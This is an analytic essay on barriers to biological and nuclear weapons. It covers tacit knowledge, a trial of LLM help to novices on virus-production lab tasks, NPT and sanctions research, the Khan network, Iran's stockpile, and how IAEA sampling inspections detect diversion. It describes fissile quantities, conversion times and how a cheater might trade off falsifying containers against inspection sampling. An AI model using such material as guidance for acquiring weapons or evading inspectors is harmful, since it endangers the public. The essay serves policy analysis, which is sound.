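Skill matters more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because builders face fewer other obstacles. Enrichment plants are expensive, conspicuous and hard to buy. The equipment and organisms for biological work have ordinary uses in medicine and industry, so many governments and experts have concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes this in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She compares the large American and Soviet programmes with the smaller covert ones of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. She concludes that biological weapons are difficult, slow and expensive to develop, and that the results rarely match the investment.

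The American programme began with no experience of biological weapons but could recruit from the country's best universities. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls the programme's former scientists telling her that they took about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough to use them as weapons. The United States ended the programme in 1969. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of her book, summarises the programme's problems before then: it had no unified management, went through several reorganisations and was usually a low priority.

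The Soviet programme was a high priority, but it had the weaknesses of Soviet planning. Supplies ran short, officials interfered, and staff focused on following procedure and sometimes faked their results. In the 1970s the government staffed a new facility with some of the country's leading virologists. They spent about five years learning weapons work, even though experienced people from another facility trained them.

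According to the interview, only these two states succeeded, and only to a limited degree, while the others failed or never got past research and development. This somewhat understates what Iraq achieved, since it later admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. But filling a warhead is easier than making one that would infect many people, and Iraq never used these weapons.

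Ouagrham-Gormley attributes most of these differences to how the programmes organised and managed their work. A biological weapon requires more kinds of expertise than any one person has, so the specialists have to learn from one another. Experience with one organism also helps little with the next, so a group that fails and switches to another organism, hoping it will be easier to handle, largely has to start again.

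Much of her evidence comes from the memories of people who worked in the programmes. Soon after the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, she asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, and he replied that of course they could. But when she asked him to go through the stages one by one, he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know at each stage, and in the end he decided it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. They may have been noticing skills they had long taken for granted, as one would expect if the knowledge was tacit. But listing the steps of almost any task makes it sound harder, so these conversations are weaker evidence than the record of what the programmes produced.

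### What secrecy costs

A ban forces anyone who breaks it to work in secret, and secrecy makes learning harder. Tacit knowledge spreads when people watch each other work and talk about their failures. A secret programme tends to keep its staff apart, and it can't easily ask outside experts for advice. In a 2012 article, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that problems of management and organisation therefore do the most damage in covert programmes.

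The cult Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its biological work from Tokyo to the area of Mount Fuji for security reasons, according to Eden and colleagues. The American and Soviet programmes had long delays and repeated failures when they transferred work between their own facilities, even though they had far more people to send with it.

Inexperience also makes a project harder to hide. Carrigan points out that tacit knowledge can help keep a nuclear programme secret, since people who have it need fewer experiments and less material. A group that learns by trial and error has to buy and test more, and every order or accident may attract attention. It also has to stay hidden longer. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent a year, a project that takes five years has a 59 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, and one that takes ten years has a 35 percent chance.

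Hiding a weapons programme is much easier for a state with a large territory and its own police force. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for two decades in breach of a treaty it had signed. A small group has to hide from its own government as well as from foreign ones.

### Groups and states that succeeded anyway

Aum Shinrikyo failed in its work on biological weapons, but it did produce sarin, a nerve agent. Its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about 20 people and injuring thousands. *The Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (Zanders, 2000) uses the cult's biological work to show that even being certain a programme exists is little help in judging what it can do. That is fair, but the sarin attacks also show that a group with money and trained chemists can kill people with a forbidden weapon.

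Aum also attracted science graduates as believers and gave them weapons work afterwards, so it didn't have to find ten specialists who each happened to be willing. The calculation for independent people would have made such a team look almost impossible. Yet despite having devoted members and several years to prepare, the cult killed far fewer people than it could have with an effective weapon, probably in part because it had to improvise and work in secret, unlike an army.

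Philip Egert, a reviewer in Eden and colleagues, writes that no case has ever supported the fear of "one rogue microbiologist" launching a devastating attack. The letter attacks of 2001 came closest. They killed five people, and the FBI concluded that a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory had carried them out alone. He died before any trial, and some scientists still doubt the case against him. If the FBI was right, one person was enough, but he already had the skill and access that a government laboratory had given him. Background checks on such people are probably more useful than attempts to keep scientific papers away from amateurs.

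The Soviet record also counts against the view that almost no one can build biological weapons. Despite the waste and faked results, Soviet scientists turned several classical agents into weapons. A defector said the country had produced hundreds of tons of one agent and tens of tons of others. Tonnage is weak evidence of how well the weapons would have worked, but poor management didn't prevent production on an enormous scale.

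The need for tacit knowledge hasn't stopped poorer states from building nuclear weapons either. Dennis cites press reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. He thinks this did little to speed up the Pakistani programme, because its scientists still had to learn how to build a bomb. They did learn, and so did the North Koreans. Dennis concludes that a state is hard to stop if it has time, resources and a civilian nuclear programme and treats the bomb as a priority. The Iranian engineers had no one to tell them about the gloves, and they probably lost some weeks and a number of centrifuges working it out for themselves.

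Missing skills mostly delay a state, though the delay may be enough to protect a temporary pause. A terrorist group is more likely to give up or turn to something simpler, because it has no secure place to spend ten years making mistakes.

### Can AI supply the missing skill?

If skill is the main barrier to biological weapons, a tool that supplies skill could remove that barrier. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, now outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that this makes much difference. According to George Mason University's summary of her views (2024), new tools, including AI, create problems that take new kinds of expertise to solve.

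In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested the question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading LLMs of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The participants had no instructions or technical help and had to work out which of the available materials they needed.

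The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with LLMs did so (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. The LLM group succeeded more often at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent) and finished that task about six days sooner. It also had a higher success rate at nearly every intermediate step in the other tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial and estimated that an LLM makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that LLMs make success less likely, to 2.62.

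Some of the details support Ouagrham-Gormley. The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and the novices couldn't always tell. Participants with LLMs asked for their materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

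But the trial doesn't show that LLMs are useless to novices. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, and that newer tools built for biology make fewer errors. Companies have also released much more capable general models since the summer of 2025.

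More than half of the group without LLMs learned to grow cells in eight weeks with no teacher, although experts had regarded this as a skill people learn from a mentor. Some tacit knowledge is evidently easier to pick up without a mentor than it used to be, now that anyone can watch videos of the techniques.

About 6 percent of participants completed the core tasks. If 50 such people tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 95 percent. Anyone who succeeded would still be far from having a weapon. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the steps, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one process or hide their work.

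Techniques also get easier without AI. Dennis gives the example of a standard method for copying DNA, which at first required one particular technician with "golden hands" and is now done by a machine that laboratories buy. Each such change removes a post that a project would otherwise have to fill. In the example of ten specialties with 20 people each, if 1 percent of people are willing, every specialty that becomes unnecessary makes the project about 5.5 times more likely to find its staff. If AI could do the work of seven of the ten specialists, the chance would rise from 4 in 100 million to about 6 in 1,000. At 20 percent willingness, it would rise only from 89 to 97 percent, because the project would probably have found its staff anyway.

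Even if AI gave a nuclear project all the skill it needed, the project would still need materials that are hard to get, such as enriched uranium. Biology has no equally strong barrier, but governments could create one. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. A lone builder with an excellent AI adviser would then still have to order the DNA he needed from one of these companies.

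## How has the nuclear regime dealt with states and suppliers set on breaking it?

Building a nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and this requirement is a barrier like the one governments might one day create around synthetic DNA. States have tried to get past it since the 1940s, some with help from private suppliers, so there is a long record of what happens when people with money and time try to break a ban.

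### How many states tried and how many succeeded

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He based this on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which Robichaud describes in Asterisk. McNamara named eight states that might get nuclear weapons by 1973 (China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel) and expected many more to follow as the weapons became cheaper.

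Of the countries on McNamara's list, only China and Israel had nuclear weapons by 1973. India tested a device a year later and South Africa built its first around 1980, so half the countries on the list eventually built one. The many others that McNamara expected to follow never did.

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017), the most careful count of attempts, goes back to the late 1930s and lists 31 countries known to have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, although another summary of the paper gives 16, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa. South Africa gave up its six warheads in 1989, leaving today's nine nuclear states. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up weapons, but they had inherited them from the Soviet Union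 and never had programmes of their own.

On these figures, more than half of the states that launched a programme got a weapon, so technical difficulty alone cannot be relied on to stop a determined government. Most of the restraint came before a programme began. Fourteen of the 31 states went no further than exploring the idea, and about 160 others are not known to have done even that, though some may have explored it without leaving a trace.

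The spread of nuclear weapons also slowed. Six states built the bomb in the 25 years before the NPT entered into force in 1970, and four have done so in the 56 years since, so the average interval between new nuclear states grew from about four years to fourteen. Of those four, only North Korea belonged to the treaty while it was working on a weapon.

### Why bomb fuel is the chokepoint

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium whose atoms can sustain a fast chain reaction. Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb because only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. The two are chemically almost identical but differ in weight by about 1 percent, so a plant usually separates them by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in a series of centrifuges until the share of uranium-235 is high enough.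 Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state that wants it has to irradiate uranium in a reactor and then extract the plutonium from the radioactive spent fuel, a step called reprocessing.

Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, estimate that a plant with 10,000 advanced centrifuges could produce about 250 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for more than ten weapons. At that rate, making one weapon a year takes roughly 1,000 centrifuges. Each centrifuge has about 100 different components, so even a plant of that size needs some 100,000 precision parts, many of them made from materials that few companies sell.

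This is why governments can leave most of the world's physicists alone and watch fairly few plants and suppliers. After India's 1974 test, the main exporting countries agreed on a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. They also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members follow voluntary guidelines on sensitive exports.

The treaty leaves a gap because it promises its members peaceful nuclear technology. A centrifuge plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make bomb fuel if its operators put the uranium through more centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?* points out that a member in good standing may produce highly enriched uranium and plutonium and stockpile them without limit, as long as the material stays under safeguards. A government can therefore come very close to a weapon without breaking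 the rules.

Miller (2017), in *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, finds that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely than other countries to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The programmes give countries technical ability, but also make them easier for foreign intelligence services to watch and more vulnerable to sanctions.

### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

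Almost all members of the NPT have stayed non-nuclear, but that alone does not show that the treaty restrained them, because states choose whether to join. Suppose that 90 of 100 states have no interest in the bomb and all of them sign, while the other ten stay out and five of those build it. None of the members and half of the non-members would then have the bomb, even though the treaty had changed nobody's behaviour.

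*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) essay, explains this selection problem by describing three types of member state. The first never wanted the bomb. The second wanted it but joined under pressure from allies or to get civilian technology, then found that inspections and the threat of punishment made a weapon too hard to get. The third joined under a government that didn't want the bomb, and the treaty constrained a later government that did, because expelling the inspectors would have revealed its plans. The treaty restrains the second and third types, but researchers can't tell them from the first, since any government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it.

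Of 13 earlier statistical studies that Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed, six found less proliferation among treaty members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to reduce the selection problem. They used what is known about each country to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that were very similar on this and other measures. In the matched sample, non-members had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for members.

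If those rates stayed constant for a decade, about half of the non-members would pursue a bomb at some point, compared with 11 percent of the members. However, matching corrects only for what researchers can measure, and a secret wish for the bomb is hard to measure. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result, and the CSIS essay describes their study as the most credible statistical answer so far. So few states have ever built a bomb that recoding one or two cases can also change a finding. The treaty probably did reduce proliferation, though perhaps by less than the nearly sixfold difference between the two rates.

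### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, argues that sanctions against nuclear programmes mostly work as a threat. Sanctions have a poor reputation because states such as Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb in spite of them, but the paper argues that this record is misleading.

In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws to penalise states that imported enrichment or reprocessing technology, and Washington began to use sanctions regularly. From then on, any government considering a bomb could expect sanctions. Those that relied heavily on American trade or protection had the most to lose, and they generally didn't start weapons programmes. The ones that went ahead were isolated, inward-looking regimes, on which sanctions have little effect. The sanctions that were imposed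 therefore mostly failed, but counting only those leaves out the states that the threat deterred.

Miller found that since the late 1970s American sanctions had deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, but had not halted programmes already under way. He used data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. Both depended on the United States for their defence and abandoned their weapons programmes under American pressure.

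Selection effects therefore make the treaty look more effective than it is and sanctions less effective. Miller's explanation is plausible, but several other things changed at about the same time. Exporters tightened their controls after 1974, and NPT membership had nearly doubled, from 46 to 91, by the 1975 review conference. It is hard to say how much each change contributed to the later decline in new programmes.

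A threat of sanctions also has to come with a believable promise to lift them if the state complies, because a government that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to give anything up. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), an essay for the Center for a New American Security, Miller argues that the United States has repeatedly broken this promise. Iraq dismantled its banned weapons programmes after the Gulf War of 1991, but the sanctions stayed, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely in the mistaken belief that the programmes were still active.

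### Allies, and states that never wanted a bomb

Alliances may deserve some of the credit given to the treaty and the threat of sanctions. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its allies. The American promises of defence that the Washington Free Beacon credits probably go a long way to explain why West Germany, Japan and South Korea, all rich or skilled enough to build a bomb, did not build one.

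Alliances don't fully explain which states built the bomb. Sweden was neutral and on McNamara's list, but it gave up its plans. Britain and France belonged to NATO and still built the bomb. Pakistan signed a mutual defence agreement with the United States in 1954, but that didn't ease its fear of India.

If nonproliferation has succeeded mainly because of American protection and pressure, that success looks less secure in the future. Bell et al. (2023) argue that every factor behind the success of American nonproliferation policy is declining, and that Washington will have to "pay more" for agreements with states that might build a bomb.

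Robichaud's own, simpler explanation is that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear weapons and decided they didn't want them, and that almost all of those governments kept to that decision. This fits Bleek's numbers, since only about one state in six is known to have explored getting them.

The treaty and lack of demand are partly connected, though they are usually presented as rival explanations for why few states have built nuclear weapons. A government may want a bomb mainly because its neighbour might get one. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in the region, and each signature gave the others less reason to want them. Argentina and Brazil both had suspicious nuclear programmes for years but gave them up. An agreement can therefore reduce the number of states willing to build a weapon, even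 without stopping any of them by force.

### The Khan network

The sceptics' best example is a supplier, Abdul Qadeer Khan. In the early 1970s Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. He went home with stolen centrifuge designs and a list of about 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. The list was perhaps as useful as the designs, because Pakistan's industry was too weak to make centrifuges without foreign help.

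According to the Arms Control Association, Khan then bought from companies or agents in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland, South Africa and Turkey, among others, and sent shipments and payments through the United Arab Emirates. In 2001 he recalled, "They literally begged us to buy their equipment."

American intelligence knew much of this. The National Security Agency routinely intercepted faxes and telexes from high-tech companies in Germany and Switzerland, and American diplomats sent Turkey dozens of protests about shipments of electrical parts. In 1979 the United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear imports. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for arming the Afghan resistance. President Carter's national security adviser told him that nonproliferation could no longer dictate policy towards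 Pakistan. The Reagan administration followed with $3.2 billion in aid and a six-year waiver of the sanctions. A 1985 law required the United States to cut off aid if Pakistan possessed a bomb. A former deputy director of the CIA says that Pakistan had one by 1987, but the White House did not apply the law until 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

By then Khan was selling as well as buying. His first major customer was Iran, in about 1987. In 1994 and 1995 his partner B.S.A. Tahir sent Iran two containers of P1 centrifuges, an older model that Pakistan no longer needed. Drawings of the more advanced P2 followed. Albright and Hinderstein say this help let Iran skip many difficult stages of research.

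In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary made it a similar offer, which included a bomb design. Iraqi weapons scientists suspected a trap and asked for a sample, which apparently never came. After Pakistan ran short of foreign currency in about 1996, North Korea received centrifuges, probably in exchange for missiles. Khan's laboratory handed out brochures at arms fairs.

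Libya placed the most ambitious order. In 1997 it bought 20 assembled P1 centrifuges and parts of the network's standard equipment. It then ordered 10,000 P2s and a workshop to make more. The P2 order required about a million components, which the network arranged to have made outside Pakistan. Libya also received drawings of nearly all of an old but well-engineered Chinese warhead, and later handed the documents to inspectors.

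Yet six years after its first purchase, Libya couldn't assemble one complete centrifuge from the big order because the network had not delivered the rotor tubes, which need a special high-strength steel. Albright and Hinderstein think the plant could have been running by the end of the decade if nobody had exposed the network. That may be optimistic, given the trouble Iran's engineers had with their own centrifuges. Libya also had few people who knew how to use its bomb design and catalogue of parts.

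In October 2003 American and British intelligence had the *BBC China*, a German-registered ship bound for Libya, diverted to an Italian port. By then they were following the network closely, partly with help from the Tinners, a Swiss family of suppliers. Searchers found parts for about 1,000 centrifuges, made in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai, but missed other centrifuge parts on board that came from Turkey.

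Pakistan arrested Khan only after Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told its president, Pervez Musharraf, that Washington was about to make the story public. Khan confessed in February 2004 to supplying Iran, Libya and North Korea. Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest until a Pakistani court released him in 2009. Pakistan never let the IAEA or any foreign government question him, and by 2006 it had prosecuted none of the colleagues it had detained. Other countries prosecuted some suppliers, but many investigations started slowly, which gave people time to destroy records.

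Khan said he had acted alone. Many experts doubt this because some shipments travelled on official cargo planes and because, according to journalists at a government briefing, he had also claimed that army chiefs approved the deals with Iran and North Korea.

His career supports the claim that willing suppliers are easy to find. Many of his suppliers did not know what their parts were for and had little reason to ask. His career is weaker evidence that people like him can't be caught, because Western governments knew about his purchases from the late 1970s and had signs of his sales by the 1990s. They left him alone mainly because his government was useful to them, a problem that stricter inspections would not have solved.

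### What governments did afterwards

In April 2004, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to criminalize helping non-state groups acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to maintain effective export controls. These requirements applied even to countries such as Malaysia, which could make centrifuge parts but had never joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

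The suppliers agreed in May 2004 that every member should have a "catch-all" rule, which lets officials block any export that might be meant for a weapons programme, even if it is not on a control list. Khan's buyers had often avoided the lists by choosing equipment just below the listed specifications.

The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003. Under it, states cooperate to stop suspect shipments at sea, in the air or on land. The initiative has no headquarters or budget of its own. Supporters cite the *BBC China* seizure as its first great success, but that seizure missed the Turkish parts, which shows how much any seizure depends on knowing what to look for.

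Evidence about how well these measures work is thin. Counting the laws that countries have passed under Resolution 1540 is easy, but those laws may not be enforced. Turkey had strengthened its export law after the American protests and then barely enforced it. Turkey and South Africa both belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group when companies there were making equipment for Khan. Membership helped those companies because other members sold to them with almost no checks.

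No private network on the scale of Khan's is publicly known to have appeared since 2004. This is encouraging, though Khan's sales went on for some 16 years before anyone made them public. The new rules also do little to stop a government that wants to sell. Albright and Hinderstein warned in 2006 that North Korea could replace Pakistan as a major supplier. According to American intelligence, North Korea was already helping Syria build a secret reactor. The work continued for three years after Resolution 1540, until Israeli aircraft destroyed the building in 2007.

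Export controls can't retrieve Khan's centrifuge designs and manufacturing manuals, which have already leaked. They are easy to copy and hide, and nobody knows how many copies exist. Parts, special steel and uranium are still much harder to pass around, so export controls are probably most useful for restricting those.

### North Korea and Libya

Khan's three customers ended up in very different positions. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and secretly extracted plutonium while a member. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for benefits that included eased sanctions. The freeze lasted eight years, during which the United States repeatedly delayed the benefits and North Korea started a secret enrichment programme. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October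 2006.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn in the treaty's first fifty years, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The second claim is true only in a narrow sense, because North Korea began collecting plutonium while it was a member. Still, the 1994 agreement held back the plutonium programme for eight years, which is a partial success if delay counts. Under Miller's theory, a state like North Korea would be expected to pursue nuclear weapons anyway, since it traded little with the West and had few ties to lose.

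Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The Arms Control Association attributes this to the investigation that followed the seizure of the ship *BBC China*. That can't be the whole explanation, because Libyan officials had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States several months before the seizure. Muammar Gaddafi wanted an end to sanctions and had watched the invasion of Iraq. His programme was also going badly, so he gave up less than it seemed.

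Muammar Gaddafi received relief from sanctions and informal assurances about his security for giving up Libya's nuclear weapons program. In 2011 NATO aircraft, with American support, helped rebels overthrow him. Miller's essay lists the intervention among the decisions that have made American promises harder to believe. North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their weapons. Libya's example may make it harder to persuade the next state to disarm.

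### Iran

Iran's nuclear programme has been in dispute for more than twenty years. When IAEA inspectors first saw its centrifuges in February 2003, they recognised the design as Dutch. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent in exchange for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, despite evidence that Iran was complying, and reimposed sanctions. Iran then exceeded the limit, as Vindobona's *IAEA Urges Iran* (2025) recounts, and eventually reached 60 percent.

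Uranium enriched to 60 percent has already undergone nearly all the separation needed to reach the 90 percent used in weapons. Natural uranium contains about 140 unwanted atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 percent enrichment there are still 26, but at 60 percent there is less than one. Before the bombing in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly what a first bomb would take, so with further enrichment Iran would have enough for about ten bombs.

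On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. Nobody from the agency has seen the plant, and its exact location is still unconfirmed.

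In *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak published what it says is the text of an IAEA report on what followed. The United States hit three nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and the Israeli strikes lasted until 24 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, but the agency replied that a safeguards agreement cannot be suspended under any circumstances. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November.

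A second war began on 28 February 2026. The first American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and nuclear sites were attacked again. The fighting eased in April. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but had access to nothing else.

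By mid-November 2026 the agency still could not account for the 440.9 kilograms or for another 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying he could not conclude that there had been no diversion. In October Grossi had said that Iran showed no signs of trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, and the gap in the agency's knowledge isn't evidence that Iran is building a bomb. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could not return to those sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met.

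Military force has probably set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but other governments now know far less about its nuclear program. Before June 2025, inspectors were in Iran's nuclear facilities almost every day. Now governments rely on satellites and spies to answer the most important question, which is where the enriched uranium is. If it survived, a small hidden plant might be enough to finish enriching it, because so little work remains.

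Iran had foreign suppliers, trained engineers and a strong motive, yet nearly four decades after its first purchase from Khan, it is not known to have a bomb. It took inspections, sanctions, a negotiated limit and two wars to delay Iran this long, and the outcome is still open. Iran's leaders can also compare their position with that of North Korea, which nobody has bombed since it tested a weapon.

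### The review conference of 2026

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. Their latest conference, at the UN in New York in the spring of 2026, ended after four weeks without an agreement, AP and Geo News reported. Members had also failed to agree on a final document at the 2015 and 2022 conferences.

These failures don't weaken anyone's legal obligations, because the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. A review conference works by consensus, so a few governments can block the final text over a single dispute. The damage is more likely to be gradual. After three failed conferences in a row, the states without nuclear weapons have less reason to think that the five recognised nuclear states will keep their side of the bargain. The regime needs the non-nuclear states' votes, export controls and sanctions to deal with the next violator.

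## How much cheating can inspectors detect?

Iran shuts the IAEA's inspectors out of its most important nuclear sites, but most other countries let them in. What they find depends on how much cheating they are looking for and whether the government has told them about the relevant buildings.

No inspectorate can promise to find every violation, and the IAEA's safeguards glossary states that "absolute assurance" is impossible. Arms controllers use a lower standard: inspectors should find violations that are large enough to matter, and find them in time for other governments to respond. An inspectorate can meet this standard while missing small violations, but it fails if it finds a large one only after the cheater has the weapon.

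### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA has quantified this standard for nuclear material. It aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 percent uranium-235). Both figures allow for material lost during manufacturing.

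How soon inspectors need to notice a loss depends on how much work the thief still has to do. The glossary estimates how long a state would need to turn different materials into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Material taken | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months |
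| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3 to 12 months |

These estimates are cautious because they assume that the state has already built its workshops, practised with substitute materials and made all the other parts of the bomb.

Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly visit could finish its bomb parts about three weeks before the next visit. The agency also makes some visits at random times so that a state can't plan around the schedule.

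The numbers date from 1977, when an advisory group proposed them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Baker notes that critics think a bomb needs only an eighth to a half of the material the agency assumes. If they are right, a state could take enough plutonium for a first bomb without reaching the amount inspectors aim to detect.

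### Checking a sample

Each government gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and the places where it keeps it. Inspectors can't measure everything on the list precisely, so they measure a random sample. Suppose a site has 100 containers and the state has falsified five of them. An inspector who checks 20 at random will miss all five only if each falsified container happens to fall among the 80 he leaves alone. The chance of that is

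80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

so he has about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one.

For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection. In this example, the inspector would have to check 37 containers to reach 90 percent and 45 to reach 95 percent. If the state had falsified only one container, he would have to check 90 to reach 90 percent.

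A cheater would therefore prefer to falsify as few containers as possible, but then he has to take a lot from each. If there are 100 containers, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium, and he wants 8 kilograms, he can empty four or take 80 grams from each. Inspectors can find empty containers with a quick, rough measurement of all 100. A rough measurement might not detect 80 missing grams, but then every container is short, so precisely measuring a few should reveal the theft. According to Baker, this is why the agency combines rough checks of many containers with precise checks of a few.

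Sensitive checks also produce false alarms, because instruments drift and clerks make mistakes. Suppose cheating is taking place at 10 of 1,000 sites, and inspections raise an alarm at 90 percent of those sites and 5 percent of the rest. Inspectors would get nine real alarms and about 50 false ones. Because an alarm doesn't prove cheating, the agency follows up by asking the state to explain, measuring again or requesting extra access.

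These probabilities apply only to what is on the list. An inspector could measure all 100 containers perfectly and still have no chance of finding an enrichment plant that the state never declared.

The list is still useful against hidden sites, because a government that has to report details must tell more lies to hide a site, and those lies may contradict each other. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. Baker quotes the agency's finding that the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed its suspected reactor.

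### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

Iraq belonged to the NPT in the 1980s, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at a nuclear centre the agency had been visiting for years. The safeguards had largely missed the programme, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), and so had American intelligence.

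The inspectors had mostly done what governments had asked, which was to check declared material. Baker finds that no state has ever tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, the kind that non-nuclear members of the NPT must accept. Iraq is at least a near exception. After it invaded Kuwait in 1990, it prepared to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, and only the bombing of its nuclear centre stopped the work. But for most of the decade Iraq had put its effort into undeclared plants, as one would expect, since it knew which buildings inspectors visited.

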